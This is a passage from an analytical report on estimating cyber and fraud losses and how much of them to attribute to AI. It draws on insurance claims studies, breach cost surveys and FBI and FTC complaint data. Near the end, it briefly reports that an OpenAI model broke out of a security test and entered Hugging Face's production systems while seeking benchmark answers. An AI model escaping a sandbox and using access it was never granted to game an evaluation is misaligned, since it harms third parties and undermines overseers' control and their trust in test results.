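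Verizon leaves out 31,502 claims on which the insurer neither paid nor reserved anything, 45% of the total. It reasons that entering each of them at its deductible would create artificial clusters in the distribution. Omitting them makes the typical claim look too large. Verizon's percentiles describe only claims with a recorded loss, yet it writes that 10 of every 100 organisations that file a claim lose more than $920,000. If the losses behind the omitted claims were all below that amount, the correct figure would be between five and six in every 100.

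The omission also matters when an analyst combines severity with frequency. If the omitted losses were close to zero, multiplying the mean of the 38,181 recorded losses by the frequency of all 69,683 claims would overstate the expected loss by 83%. The mean and the frequency should cover the same claims, either all of them or only those with a loss.

Treating every zero-dollar claim as a small loss would be wrong too. Insurers probably refused some of them, and a refused claim could be for any amount. Others may come from excess policies, which pay only after an underlying policy has reached its limit. If an excess policy starts at $10 million, a payment of zero shows only that the loss was below $10 million. The likelihood handles this case correctly, since F($10 million) is close to 1 and the claim therefore has almost no influence on the fit.

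About 0.7% of claims reached the policy limit. Verizon keeps them at the recorded amount and thinks they make little difference. That is surely right for the median, but these claims could make up more than a quarter of the top 2.5% if they all fell there. The problem is worst for failures in widely used software, where the top 2.5% of recorded losses exceed $100 million and Verizon describes the extreme values as caps on coverage. Policies also have sublimits, which are lower caps on particular costs such as income lost through a supplier's outage. These keep part of a loss out of the records even when the whole claim is well below the main limit. Both kinds of cap bias the largest recorded losses downwards.

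Stacked policies bias the figures in both directions. A large company may buy several layers of cover from different insurers, each starting where the last one stops. Because the policyholders are anonymous, Verizon cannot reliably link the layers, so a claim on a lower policy understates the loss by omitting anything the higher policies paid. The higher policies, known as excess policies, pay only for large losses, so including them adds large losses to the sample, and any duplicate Verizon missed counts one attack twice. Excess policies make up 26% of healthcare claims and 1.5% of claims from companies with revenue under $25 million, so differences in loss size between these groups partly reflect differences in policy type.

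60% of the 2025 claims were still open. Verizon excludes that year from its comparisons over time but apparently includes it in the overall percentiles, which cover about 2,400 more claims than the yearly chart. This probably understates losses, because lawsuits arrive late. Liability made up 11% of known losses in 2023 and only 4% in 2024, and Verizon warns that many of the 2024 cases may not have been settled yet. Losses on some open claims may instead be overstated, because reserves can turn out too high.

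### The rise from 2019 to 2024

Losses grew much faster than US consumer prices, which rose by about 23% over the period. The last column shows Verizon's figures adjusted for that inflation.

| Point in the distribution | 2019 | 2024 | Rise | Rise after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $60,000 | $110,000 | 80% | 46% |
| Exceeded by the top 10% | $435,000 | $1.05 million | 141% | 96% |
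| Exceeded by the top 2.5% | $2.44 million | $5.14 million | 111% | 71% |

Verizon concludes that breaches have actually become more expensive. Claims from 2024 are still developing, so the final figures will probably be higher, which supports this conclusion. But the study doesn't include deductibles or company sizes by year, and a change in either could account for much of the rise. The hypothetical increase in deductibles above, from $10,000 to $25,000, moved the median by more than the 46% in the table. In 2023, when the largest losses spiked, the number of claims on excess policies with large deductibles had slightly more than doubled.

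Changes in how insurers code their claims can look like changes in harm. Business interruption rose from 21% of known losses in 2023 to 32% in 2024, but 2024 was the first year in which the dataset properly tracked interruption caused by a supplier as a separate category. That category made up 13% of known losses, and without it the business interruption share would have been about 19%. Some of the increase may be real, since 2024 had several widespread software outages, but the new category could also include losses that insurers had previously filed under "unknown".

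The rise also varied by type of attack. In business email compromise, criminals typically impersonate a supplier and persuade a company to send a payment to the wrong account. The median loss from these attacks stayed in the mid-$50,000s, so it probably fell after inflation. An analyst who fitted one curve to all cyber losses would miss this difference, which matters a great deal if AI helps with some types of attack more than others.

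### Why insurers disagree about 2025

Three insurers' reports on 2025 seem to conflict. Coalition (2026) announced that its average loss had fallen by 19%, while At-Bay's reached a record high. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), from one of the world's largest insurers, shows the average for its biggest US clients nearly doubling.

Client size is an obvious explanation, since Chubb's biggest clients have revenue of $1 billion or more, whereas Coalition and At-Bay mostly insure much smaller companies. Insurers also define small and large companies differently, so the table compares the closest groups. The figure for Coalition's smallest clients comes from Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026), and Insurance Journal matches Chubb's averages to company sizes.

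| Clients | Coalition | At-Bay | Chubb, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −15%, to $77,000 (under $25 million) | +26%, to $180,000 (under $25 million) | −34%, to $142,000 (under $100 million) |
| Larger | −7%, to $268,000 (over $100 million) | −32%, to $314,000 ($100–500 million) | +23%, to $759,000 ($100–999 million) |
| $1 billion or more | No separate figure | No separate figure | +100%, to $4.4 million |
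| All | −19%, to $116,000 | +2%, to $221,000 | No overall figure |

Company size explains why the other two insurers did not report a doubling, but the insurers still disagree within each row. Among small companies, At-Bay's average rose while the other two insurers' averages fell. Among larger ones, Chubb's average rose while At-Bay's fell by a third. The size groups are not perfectly comparable, because At-Bay's top group includes some clients with revenue of up to $5 billion.

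Chubb's loss per policy for large clients rose by 31%, from about $336,000 in 2024 to $441,000 in 2025, calculated by multiplying claim frequency by severity. The average claim doubled, but the number of claims fell from 15.16 to 9.95 per 100 policies. If the claims that disappeared were mostly small, their disappearance alone would have raised the average by up to half.

The effect of policy terms is harder to test because none of the three reports gives the deductibles behind its averages. Chubb says it has used lower limits since 2021. Lower limits cap more losses, which would slow the rise in its average, so they cannot explain the increase. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Data* (2025) describes how insurers first sold narrow cover and later removed sublimits and shortened waiting periods. Such changes raise recorded losses even when the attacks stay the same.

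Differences in definition matter more. Coalition's 2025 report valued claims at six months of age to compare years without projections. At-Bay projects each claim to its final cost, so its figures should be higher. This may be one reason its average for small companies is more than double Coalition's. At-Bay also counts lawsuits under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, an old wiretapping law that lawyers now use against website tracking tools. These lawsuits made up 34% of its third-party liability claims in 2025, and many involve no attack.

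The 19% fall at Coalition depends on a revision. Coalition originally gave an average of $115,000 for 2024, but a fall of 19% to $116,000 implies a 2024 figure of about $143,000. Against the figure first published, the average did not fall. For clients with revenue over $100 million, it rose by 18%, from $228,000 to $268,000. Coalition's announcement doesn't explain the revision, which could reflect late-developing claims or a change of method.

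At-Bay's ransomware figures appear inconsistent. One in three claims involved business interruption and cost $510,000 on average, while the rest averaged $168,000. These figures imply an overall average of about $282,000, but the headline average is $508,000. Perhaps only the headline average includes projected future costs. If so, projections make up almost half of the reported severity for 2025.

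Different definitions can't easily explain why two insurers' averages moved in opposite directions. Coalition's average for funds transfer fraud, in which criminals trick a company or its bank into sending money, fell by 14% to $141,000. At-Bay's average for financial fraud rose by 21% to $123,000. These averages are close enough to suggest that the two categories are similar.

Chance probably explains much of the difference between the insurers' figures. The Akira ransomware group accounted for more than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims, and 86% of its attacks hit companies using SonicWall equipment. An insurer with more SonicWall users would have had a worse year. In Coalition's 2025 report, average losses at energy companies rose by more than 1,200% in a single year. At-Bay's record high was only 2% above the year before and 4% above 2021, less than inflation over those four years. None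 of the three sets of figures is good evidence of a general trend in 2025.

### Two per cent of claims, half of the cost

The *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025) from NetDiligence, a cyber risk firm, covers 10,402 claims collected from insurers for incidents between 2020 and 2024. Companies with at least $2 billion in revenue made 2% of the claims but accounted for 51% of the $4.8 billion total cost. Their average incident cost $10.3 million, compared with $264,000 for smaller companies.

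Because average losses differ so much between small and large companies, a small change in who files claims can look like a change in severity. If large companies' share of claims rose from 2% to 3% and nothing else changed, the overall average would rise by about a fifth. The "small" company categories in Verizon's and NetDiligence's studies also can't be combined, because the revenue cutoff is $25 million in Verizon's and $2 billion in NetDiligence's.

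The averages for large companies are unstable. They rose from $6.4 million in 2020 to $20.5 million in 2021, when a single incident cost more than $500 million, and were down to $3 million by 2024. All five years' averages are based on only 235 claims, and the latest claims may still grow. A doubling like Chubb's is well within this variation. Company size is also an imperfect guide to the worst losses, since two of the eight incidents that cost more than $100 million happened at companies with revenue under $700 million.

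NetDiligence also asks insurers to estimate the full cost of each incident, including the deductible and costs the policy excluded. Insurance payments covered 69% of this cost for smaller companies and 27% for large ones. The study gives 32% for all companies, although its averages for the two groups imply about 48%. The share for smaller companies was 81% in the previous edition, even though the two editions' five-year periods overlap by four years.

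A study of 5,500 claims by the broker Willis seems to contradict this. Willis found that insurance adequately covered more than 95% of average data breach losses and 90% of average first-party losses (the policyholder's own costs), according to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). Both results may be right, because a policy can cover an average loss and still fall far short in the rare disaster that dominates total cost, and because NetDiligence counts the deductible as uncovered.

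Verizon's figures already include the deductible, so dividing them by 0.69 would count it twice. To scale them up, the analyst needs the excluded costs alone, as a share of ground-up loss, and NetDiligence's headline percentages do not separate those costs.

### Harms that never become cyber claims

Cyber claims come only from organisations that bought cyber insurance, so they omit uninsured companies and individuals, such as a pensioner who sends her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice. Even an insured company may lack the relevant cover. The American Academy of Actuaries gives the example of a firm whose claim for an interruption is refused because it chose not to buy business interruption cover. Verizon's figures also leave out damage to reputation and other costs outside the claim.

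Much of the harm from a cyberattack can fall outside the company attacked. Chubb describes the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped the carmaker's production for five weeks. The company reported a pre-tax loss of £485 million, but the estimated loss to the UK economy was £1.9 billion, and more than 5,000 organisations were affected. A supplier can make a cyber claim for lost orders only if its policy covers interruptions at another company.

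The gap is even wider for AI, because a chatbot that encourages self-harm, a biased credit model or a sexual deepfake can do serious damage without breaching a computer system. Cyber claims data are much better suited to AI-assisted fraud and hacking, and to accidents such as an employee uploading customers' personal data to a public chatbot, which Chubb lists among its AI-related incidents.

Since 2025, some insurers have introduced exclusions for AI, which could remove AI losses from claims data. A company that knows its policy excludes AI may not file a claim, so the loss is missing from the data (truncation). If the company files and the insurer refuses to pay, the claim is recorded at zero dollars, and an analyst could mistake it for a loss below the deductible. A sublimit for AI would leave the claim in the data but cap its size. In each case, recorded AI losses could fall while actual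 losses rose.

The two cyber insurers that have stated a position show little sign of this so far. Chubb says its cyber products cover AI-related incidents and advises buyers to look carefully at alternatives with sublimits or narrower cover. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) links to a company post from December 2026 arguing that most AI risk belongs in cyber policies and in professional liability policies for technology firms. Both companies sell this cover, though, and neither represents the rest of the market.

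The claims studies from Verizon, At-Bay and Chubb do not report how many claims insurers refused because AI was involved, so they cannot show whether AI exclusions are keeping losses out of the data. An analyst with access to the claim files could compare the share of claims refused before and after each insurer changed its policy wording. An AI exclusion in a general liability policy would not affect cyber claims data, but it could keep injuries and property damage out of the only insurance record that would have contained them.

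### Building a severity distribution by company size

Someone with access to individual claims can correct most of these problems, but published totals are not enough. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) describes the data US insurers have had to give their regulators, including the number of claims, losses paid and incurred, and the number of policies. These data show how often claims occur and the mean loss per claim, but not how widely losses vary.

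1. **Fix the definition.** Decide whether a loss includes the deductible, recovered funds and lawsuits that involve no attack. Ground-up loss after recoveries is a sensible choice for estimating economic harm, with privacy lawsuits in a separate file.
2. **Collect the terms of each claim.** The analyst needs the incident date, the company's revenue, the deductible, the limit and sublimits, the amounts paid and reserved, and whether the claim is open. For zero-dollar claims, the reason for non-payment is essential. The American Academy of Actuaries warns that insurers collect different fields and that old computer systems often lack the newer ones.
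3. **Join the layers.** Combine all policies that responded to one event, so that each attack appears once with its full insured loss. Where a higher layer is missing, treat the known amount as a lower bound.
4. **Put the claims on the same footing.** Convert losses to one year's prices. Then project open claims using older ones at the same age, with a separate pattern for liability. For example, if past claims grew by 30% between their first and third years, a one-year-old claim of $100,000 becomes $130,000.
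5. **Fit the distribution within each size group.** Use the censored likelihood for losses below the deductible and at the limit, and set refused claims aside. Attack types that behave differently, such as ransomware and payment fraud, need their own curves if there are enough claims.
6. **Share information between groups.** The largest companies have too few claims for a reliable separate fit. The analyst can let the typical loss rise smoothly with revenue, so that the many smaller claims help to locate the curve, and should then check that the result still fits the large companies.
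7. **Test what the answer depends on.** Refit without the largest claim, without the latest year and with different development patterns. If the mean changes greatly, report the average cost up to a fixed amount, such as $5 million per event, and estimate the excess above it separately.
8. **Weight the groups by exposure.** Multiply each group's mean by its own frequency, using the same definition of a claim, and then combine the groups in proportion to the number of companies in the population of interest. Weighting by the number of claims would reproduce the insurer's mix of clients.

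An analyst without the files can still use Verizon's percentiles as rough reference points for losses at US companies in each revenue group. The percentiles describe insured losses on which an insurer paid or reserved money, so the analyst would need to pair them with the rate of such claims per policy, which the study does not give.

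## Using published breach costs and fraud complaints

An analyst without access to insurers' files can find free dollar figures in breach cost surveys, databases of publicly known losses and fraud complaints. Some of these sources include losses that cyber policies don't cover, such as a private investor's lost savings. But how cases are selected differs between sources, and two honestly calculated figures for the cost of a breach can differ more than a hundredfold.

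### IBM's average and Verizon's median

The Ponemon Institute conducts a yearly breach cost survey for IBM, which sponsors it and analyses the results. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, at an average cost of $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). That is 60 times the $83,000 median in Verizon's study of insurance claims. Verizon's claims all come from US policyholders, so the survey's US average is a closer comparison. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) puts that average at $11.5 million, which is 139 times the median claim.

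Ponemon uses activity-based costing. Instead of asking each organisation for a single total, it adds up the costs of detecting and escalating the breach, notifying the people affected, responding afterwards, and lost business. Suppose a retailer spends $300,000 on investigators, $50,000 on letters to customers and $250,000 on lawyers, and estimates that the customers who left would have brought in $900,000. Its cost in the survey would be $1.5 million. Verizon's figures omit damage to reputation, so they would include at most $600,000 of this.

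Much of the gap between the survey's US average and Verizon's figure comes from comparing a mean with a median. Verizon doesn't disclose its mean, but it is at least $1 million, and using it instead of the median shrinks the gap from 139-fold to at most 11.5-fold. One loss in 40 in Verizon's data exceeds $5 million. A lognormal curve through that point and the median would have a mean of about $740,000, which is below the true mean, so the largest losses must be even more extreme than the curve implies.

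The choice of organisations explains some of the rest. With NetDiligence's averages of $10.3 million for the largest companies and $264,000 for the rest, a sample in which 47% of organisations were large would average $4.99 million. No mix of the two groups would average $11.5 million, so company size can't fully explain the US figure. The events also differ, since Verizon's claims include many payments sent to fraudsters, while Ponemon looks for organisations that have had a data breach.

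The survey also counts more costs than the claims data. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) attributes 63% of the total to detection and escalation together with lost business. If the same split holds in the US, the remaining costs come to about $4.3 million. A comparable insured cost would probably be higher, because insurers pay for investigators and some lost income. But $4.3 million is already a possible value for Verizon's undisclosed mean, so the survey and the claims data may be consistent.

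The survey is weaker evidence of a trend. The global average rose by 12% in a year, but a few expensive breaches can move the average of 602 organisations. If the standard deviation of costs were twice the mean, the change between two samples of this size would have a standard error of roughly 12%, as large as the rise. Earlier editions left very small and very large breaches out of the average, which makes it steadier but removes the losses that matter most to a damage function.

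The survey also cannot show how often breaches occur, because every organisation in it has already had one. Ransomware affected 39% of them, up from 34% a year earlier, but that share could rise even if ransomware attacks became rarer, as long as other breaches fell faster.

### Databases of publicly known losses

Advisen, a US company, sells a database of cyber events that it finds in news reports, regulators' publications, state websites for breach notices and other vendors' data. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, used a version with 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020, more than 80% of them at US organisations. They removed every event that lacked a dollar loss, the company's revenue or its number of employees. This left 3,792 events, or 2.9% of the total, although they report roughly 2.6%.

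The events that remain are unlikely to be typical. Malavasi and colleagues note that companies are reluctant to report cyber incidents for fear of losing customers' trust. A dollar figure usually becomes public because a court approved a settlement, a regulator imposed a fine, or the loss was big enough to mention in the company's accounts. All of these are more likely after a large loss, and journalists also prefer to cover large losses.

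A database that is more likely to include large losses than small ones can overstate the average loss. Suppose that for every $10 million loss there are 99 losses of $100,000, so the true mean is $199,000. If a large loss has a 30% chance of entering the database with a dollar figure and a small one has a 1% chance, the mean in the database will be $2.4 million, 12 times too high. An analyst who fits the tail of Advisen's losses has the same problem, because the missing small losses make large ones seem more common than they are.

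Selection also makes the trend hard to interpret. Malavasi and colleagues found that the number of events rose until 2014 and then seemed to decline, while the mean and median loss increased. Attacks may have become rarer and more costly, or Advisen may have recorded fewer small events in later years. Recent lawsuits may also not yet have produced a settlement. The recorded amounts are not all comparable either, since the database includes fines and litigated sums where available, and a fine may be only a small part of an incident's cost.

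The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a US non-profit, publishes a free *Chronology of Data Breaches*, compiled largely from the notices that organisations must send to state and federal authorities. The Chronology measures the size of a breach by the number of personal records exposed, because the notices do not give direct monetary losses. An analyst therefore needs a formula to convert record counts into dollar losses. Malavasi and colleagues cite a Ponemon and IBM study that found a linear relation between the logarithms of the number of records and the loss, but they add that researchers still dispute it.

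With a slope of 0.75, that line predicts that a breach of 100 times as many records would cost about 32 times as much, whereas a flat price per record would make it cost 100 times as much. If losses scatter symmetrically around the line on the logarithmic scale, converting its prediction back into dollars gives the median loss for a breach of that size, which underestimates the mean.

Notification laws generally apply when personal data leaks. A new state law can add entries to breach records even if attacks don't change. Ransomware that stops a factory, or a fraudulent email that leads an accountant to pay the wrong supplier, may never produce a notice.

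Disclosure duties may also affect which incidents reach researchers. Mengesha and colleagues looked at financial firms in Verizon's yearly breach report, which is separate from its claims study. In the year to October 2024, about 87% of the recorded incidents at large firms were confirmed breaches, compared with 28% across the whole sector. They suspect that disclosure duties lead large firms to investigate breaches thoroughly, and that these firms deal with lesser incidents internally. They doubt that attackers succeed so often against large firms. Over the next year, recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 while the sector's total rose by 40%. The size of the firm was unknown for most of the sector's breaches.

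### What securities filings add

In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Each filing includes a date and the name of a company whose revenue is public. Because the number of listed companies is known, an analyst can also calculate how often they disclose material incidents.

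These disclosures are much less useful for estimating severity. Four days is too short for companies to know what an attack will cost, and the rule requires them to describe the likely impact but not to give a dollar amount. The analyst has to look for the amount in later quarterly and annual reports, where companies may combine it with other expenses.

Materiality also depends on the size of the company. If every company drew the line at 0.5% of revenue, one with $100 million in revenue would disclose losses of $500,000 or more, while one with $10 billion would disclose only losses of $50 million or more. The larger company would appear to suffer far worse attacks even if both had the same losses. This is truncation with a different threshold for each company. The usual correction requires a known threshold, but materiality is a judgement and companies don't publish a fixed cutoff.

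### What the FBI's complaint totals measure

Fraud against individuals rarely appears in breach surveys or securities filings, but many victims complain to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses for 2025. FBI analysts review complaints where appropriate, give each one a single crime type and an adjusted loss, and may later revise both. They remove duplicate losses as far as they can, but two filings by the same person may still count as two complaints.

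Investment fraud was the costliest type. Both its complaints and its losses grew quickly, but at different rates.

| Investment fraud | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 47,919 | 72,984 | +52% |
| Reported losses | $6.57 billion | $8.65 billion | +32% |
| Loss per complaint | $137,100 | $118,500 | −14% |

The loss per complaint fell, perhaps because fraudsters took less from each victim or because more people with small losses decided to complain. The second change would raise the number of complaints even if fraud did not increase.

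Complaint counts and dollar losses can move in opposite directions. Complaints about phishing and spoofing fell by 36% between 2023 and 2025, while losses rose more than elevenfold, from $19 million to $216 million. An analyst could therefore report phishing as falling or rising, depending on the measure. Each complaint has only one crime type, so some of the change may come from how analysts classify a phishing email that leads to another fraud.

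For attacks on businesses, the FBI's dollar figures can be far too low. In 2025 it recorded 3,611 ransomware complaints and $32.3 million in losses, an average of about $9,000 each, while At-Bay's average ransomware claim was $508,000. The FBI says its figure normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and outside help with recovery, and that some victims give no amount. The ransomware losses it recorded also fell by 79% in 2024 and then more than doubled in 2025, although complaints rose steadily in both years.

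Published figures for the cost of data breaches can differ widely. Losses in the FBI's 3,963 data breach complaints came to $435 million, or about $110,000 each. Multiplying that number of complaints by IBM's global average would give $19.8 billion, 45 times as much. Neither total is a sound estimate of what those breaches cost, because the first may omit many costs and the second assumes that every complainant resembles an organisation in Ponemon's sample.

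### Where the 4.8% complaint rate comes from

Most fraud victims never complain to an authority, so analysts often scale up complaint totals. A common multiplier is about 20, based on an estimate that 4.8% of victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) bases this estimate on surveys sponsored by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in 2005, 2011 and 2017.

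Mengesha and colleagues applied this multiplier to FBI complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud, which they treat as a stand-in for scams using deepfakes. They estimated 850,000 victims in 2024 from about 42,000 complaints, and 1.24 million in 2025 from 62,000. They rate their confidence in the harm estimate as low. The multiplier does not affect the trend, because it is the same in both years.

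The 4.8% complaint rate is a poor match for FBI complaints because it also counts complaints made elsewhere, including to Better Business Bureaus, which just over 2% of victims contacted. Anderson found that less than 1% of victims complained to any state authority or federal agency, including the FBI, so the multiplier for FBI complaints should be more than 100. The rate also varies widely by type of fraud. Around 20% of debt-relief fraud victims complained to an official body or a Better Business Bureau, compared with less than 1% of people who bought fraudulent weight-loss products, which gives multipliers of about 5 and more than 100.

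Losses in the surveys were also small. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) notes that the median loss in the 2017 survey was $100, and that three-quarters of victims who gave an amount lost $250 or less. The average loss in investment fraud complaints to the FBI is about a thousand times that median. Somebody who has lost their retirement savings may be much more willing to file a complaint than somebody who has lost $100 on diet pills. Shame could have the opposite effect. The 4.8% reporting rate is for small losses, so it provides little evidence about either effect.

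### Why multiplying dollars is worse

Suppose 10,000 people lose $200 each and 4.5% of them complain, while another 100 people lose $100,000 each and 35% of them complain.

| Group | Victims | True loss | Complaints | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost $200 each | 10,000 | $2 million | 450 | $90,000 |
| Lost $100,000 each | 100 | $10 million | 35 | $3.5 million |
| Total | 10,100 | $12 million | 485 | $3.59 million |

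Dividing the 485 complaints by the overall complaint rate of 4.8% gives almost exactly the right number of victims. But dividing the reported loss by the same rate gives $74.8 million, more than six times the true loss, because the complaints cover 30% of the money lost. To estimate total dollars, an analyst has to divide each group's reported loss by that group's complaint rate.

With the same numbers, a change in reporting can look like a change in fraud even when the amount of fraud stays the same. If the complaint rate among people with large losses doubled to 70%, complaints would rise by only 7%, but reported losses would nearly double. If the rate rose by half among people with small losses instead, complaints would rise by 46% and reported losses by about 1%. Reporting rates can change for mundane reasons. The FTC notes that making its reporting website easier to use substantially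 increased the number of reports.

The FTC has done a similar calculation with real data, using complaint rates from Raval's *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2020). Raval matched the victims in nine law enforcement cases with complaints about the same companies. On average, 2.0% of victims had complained in cases with average losses below $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with higher losses. The cases also differed in the type of fraud and the victims' demographics, so the size of the loss may not explain the whole difference.

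For 2024, people reported losing $154 million in amounts under $1,000 and $12.6 billion in larger amounts. Dividing the first by 2.0% and the second by 6.7% gives the FTC's high estimate of $195.9 billion for all consumer fraud. About 90% of that estimate comes from individual losses of at least $10,000, although none of the nine cases had an average loss that high. The FTC also gives a deliberately low estimate, which assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it. The table adds two assumptions between these extremes.

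| Share of losses of $10,000 or more that victims report | Estimated fraud losses, 2024 |
|---|---|
| 6.7% (FTC's high estimate) | $195.9 billion |
| 20% | $79 billion |
| 50% | $43 billion |
| 100% (FTC's low estimate) | $31.3 billion |

The total therefore varies by a factor of six depending on one unknown rate. Applying the 4.8% rate to the FBI's investment fraud losses for 2024 would give $137 billion for that crime alone, more than four times the FTC's low estimate for all fraud. News coverage can omit this uncertainty. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that losses in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion. A reader who copied that number into a damage function would be treating the top of the range as the estimate.

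### Which figure to use for what

A typical loss helps locate the middle of a severity distribution, and a total provides a check on frequency and mean severity together, but few published figures are suitable for either purpose.

| Figure | Typical loss | Total loss | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon's median, $83,000 | Yes, for US companies whose claim has a recorded loss | No | Middle of the severity distribution |
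| IBM's average, $4.99 million | No | No | Gauging costs that insurers leave out |
| Advisen's dollar losses | No | No | Studying large losses, with a correction for selection |
| Privacy Rights Clearinghouse records | No | No | Counting breaches that led to a notice |
| Securities filings | No | No | Identifying and dating large incidents |
| FBI reported losses | No | Only as a rough lower limit | Following one type of fraud, with separate evidence on reporting |
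| FTC estimate, $31.3–195.9 billion | No | Yes, as a range | Checking a model of all US consumer fraud |
| 4.8% complaint rate | No | No | Estimating the number of victims of small consumer frauds |

Multiplying a median loss by the number of events does not give a reliable total. For Verizon's 38,181 claims with a recorded loss, it would give $3.2 billion, while a mean of even $1 million would give $38 billion. IBM's figure is a mean, but multiplying it by a number of breaches works only if those breaches are of the same kinds, and at the same kinds of organisation, as those in the survey.

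Adding the FBI and FTC totals would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes some of the FBI's complaints. The FBI's total also includes almost $1.6 billion from complainants outside the US, which an analyst should subtract before dividing by the US population.

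## Deciding how much loss to attribute to AI

Claims, surveys and complaints provide dollar figures for losses, but calibrating a damage function also requires estimating how much of each loss to attribute to AI. Published estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from a quarter of malicious breaches to no losses at all. The range is this wide mainly because the estimates measure different things for different groups of victims.

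### Use, necessity and extra loss

Suppose a fraudster asks a language model to write an email in the style of a supplier, and a company's accountant sends $200,000 to the wrong account. The fraudster used AI but may not have needed it, since many fraudsters can write a convincing email without help. But if the model also helped him study the company's invoices, and he would otherwise have asked for $150,000, AI added $50,000 to a fraud that would have happened anyway.

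Suppose a fraudster used AI to steal $200,000 and would have stolen $150,000 without it. An analyst could record an AI loss of $200,000 because the fraudster used AI, nothing because he didn't need it, or $50,000 because that is the extra loss. All three are defensible, but only the extra loss can go into a damage function as AI's contribution.

Evidence can settle whether somebody used AI. Police might seize a fraudster's computer, or the model's developer might find the conversation in its logs. It is harder to establish whether the fraud required AI and how much loss AI added, because both depend on what would have happened without it, which nobody observes. The fraudster might have hired a translator or given up. The answers also depend on the baseline, since a comparison with the previous year's models would attribute less of the loss to AI than a comparison with no AI at all.

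### Attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems and failures of AI systems

AI can be the attacker's tool, the attacker's target or the thing that goes wrong. Each case needs its own damage function, because the relevant capability belongs to a different system and the opportunities for harm differ.

| AI's role | Example | Whose AI matters | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack using AI | A cloned voice orders a payment | The attacker's | Attempted attacks |
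| Attack on an AI system | A hacker extracts private training data from a company's model | The victim's | AI systems in use |
| Failure of an AI system | A self-driving car hits a pedestrian | The operator's | Miles driven |

Attacks on AI systems made up 21% of breaches in the 2026 edition of IBM's survey, up from 13% a year earlier, according to a law firm's summary, Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The most common causes were compromised plug-ins and other connected software (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). Either weakness could have exposed an ordinary database, so many of these breaches might have happened even if the company hadn't installed AI.

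The same summary gives 43% for incidents involving "shadow AI", meaning AI that employees use without permission. Adding this to the 21% for attacks on AI systems and the 25% for attacks using AI would be wrong, because one breach can belong to all three groups and the percentages may not share a denominator.

Some events are hard to classify. The *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) from the cyber insurer Resilience describes how an OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while looking for the answers to a benchmark. This was both an AI attack on Hugging Face and a failure of OpenAI's AI system, and both companies said that nobody had intended harm. An analyst can handle such cases by recording AI's role and human intent in separate fields.

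### What IBM, the FBI, Resilience and Verizon counted

| Source | Who decides | What counts | Earlier answer | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Breached organisations | AI-enabled attacks | About 16% of malicious breaches (2025 edition) | 25% of malicious breaches (2026 edition) |
| FBI | Victims and FBI analysts | Any reference to AI in the complaint | None | 6.0% of investment fraud complaints and 7.3% of losses (2025) |
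| Resilience | The insurer | Losses attributable to AI | None | No losses (first half of 2026) |
| Verizon | Researchers, and later Anthropic | AI-written emails, and later misuse of an AI model | About 10% of malicious emails (2025 edition) | 793 banned actors, with no share of breaches (2026 edition) |

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) describes the one-in-four figure as a 56% increase, which implies about 16% a year earlier. It does not explain how organisations decided that an attack had used AI. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) gives the same global figure as a share of organisations instead of malicious breaches. The denominator matters because, if only half of all breaches were malicious, a quarter of the malicious ones would be an eighth of the total.

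Deepfake impersonation made up 45% of the AI-enabled attacks, malware 19% and phishing 17%. These shares may partly reflect how easily victims can notice that AI was used. A company discovers a deepfake when the real chief executive denies making the call, but a well-written phishing email looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

Of the 72,984 investment fraud complaints the FBI received in 2025, 4,356 were labelled "AI related", and these accounted for $632 million of the $8.65 billion lost. The FBI defines the label as a reference to AI in the information reported. A complaint about a fake "AI trading robot" could therefore qualify even if the fraudsters used no AI, while a victim who unknowingly chatted with a language model for months would not mention AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* nonetheless describes the $632 million as confirmed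 AI-assisted fraud.

The FBI argues that many victims don't realise AI is involved, and cites the gap between the $632 million and the total as evidence. The claim is plausible, but the gap doesn't prove it, because the same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI.

Businesses mention AI even less often. Only 135 of 24,768 complaints about business email compromise (0.5%) had the label. AI probably isn't that much rarer in these frauds than in the breaches IBM studied, so much of the difference likely comes from the sources' different ways of identifying AI use.

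The insurer Resilience found no losses attributable to AI in the first half of 2026, but it also says attackers have used AI to improve social engineering, the manipulation of people into sending money or granting access. It attributes 85% of incurred losses in that period to social engineering. If AI made some of those attacks succeed or cost more, it contributed to the losses. Resilience seems to mean that it saw no losses from new kinds of attack, such as hijacking a company's AI agent. It says that none of the losses it did see "needed AI to happen".

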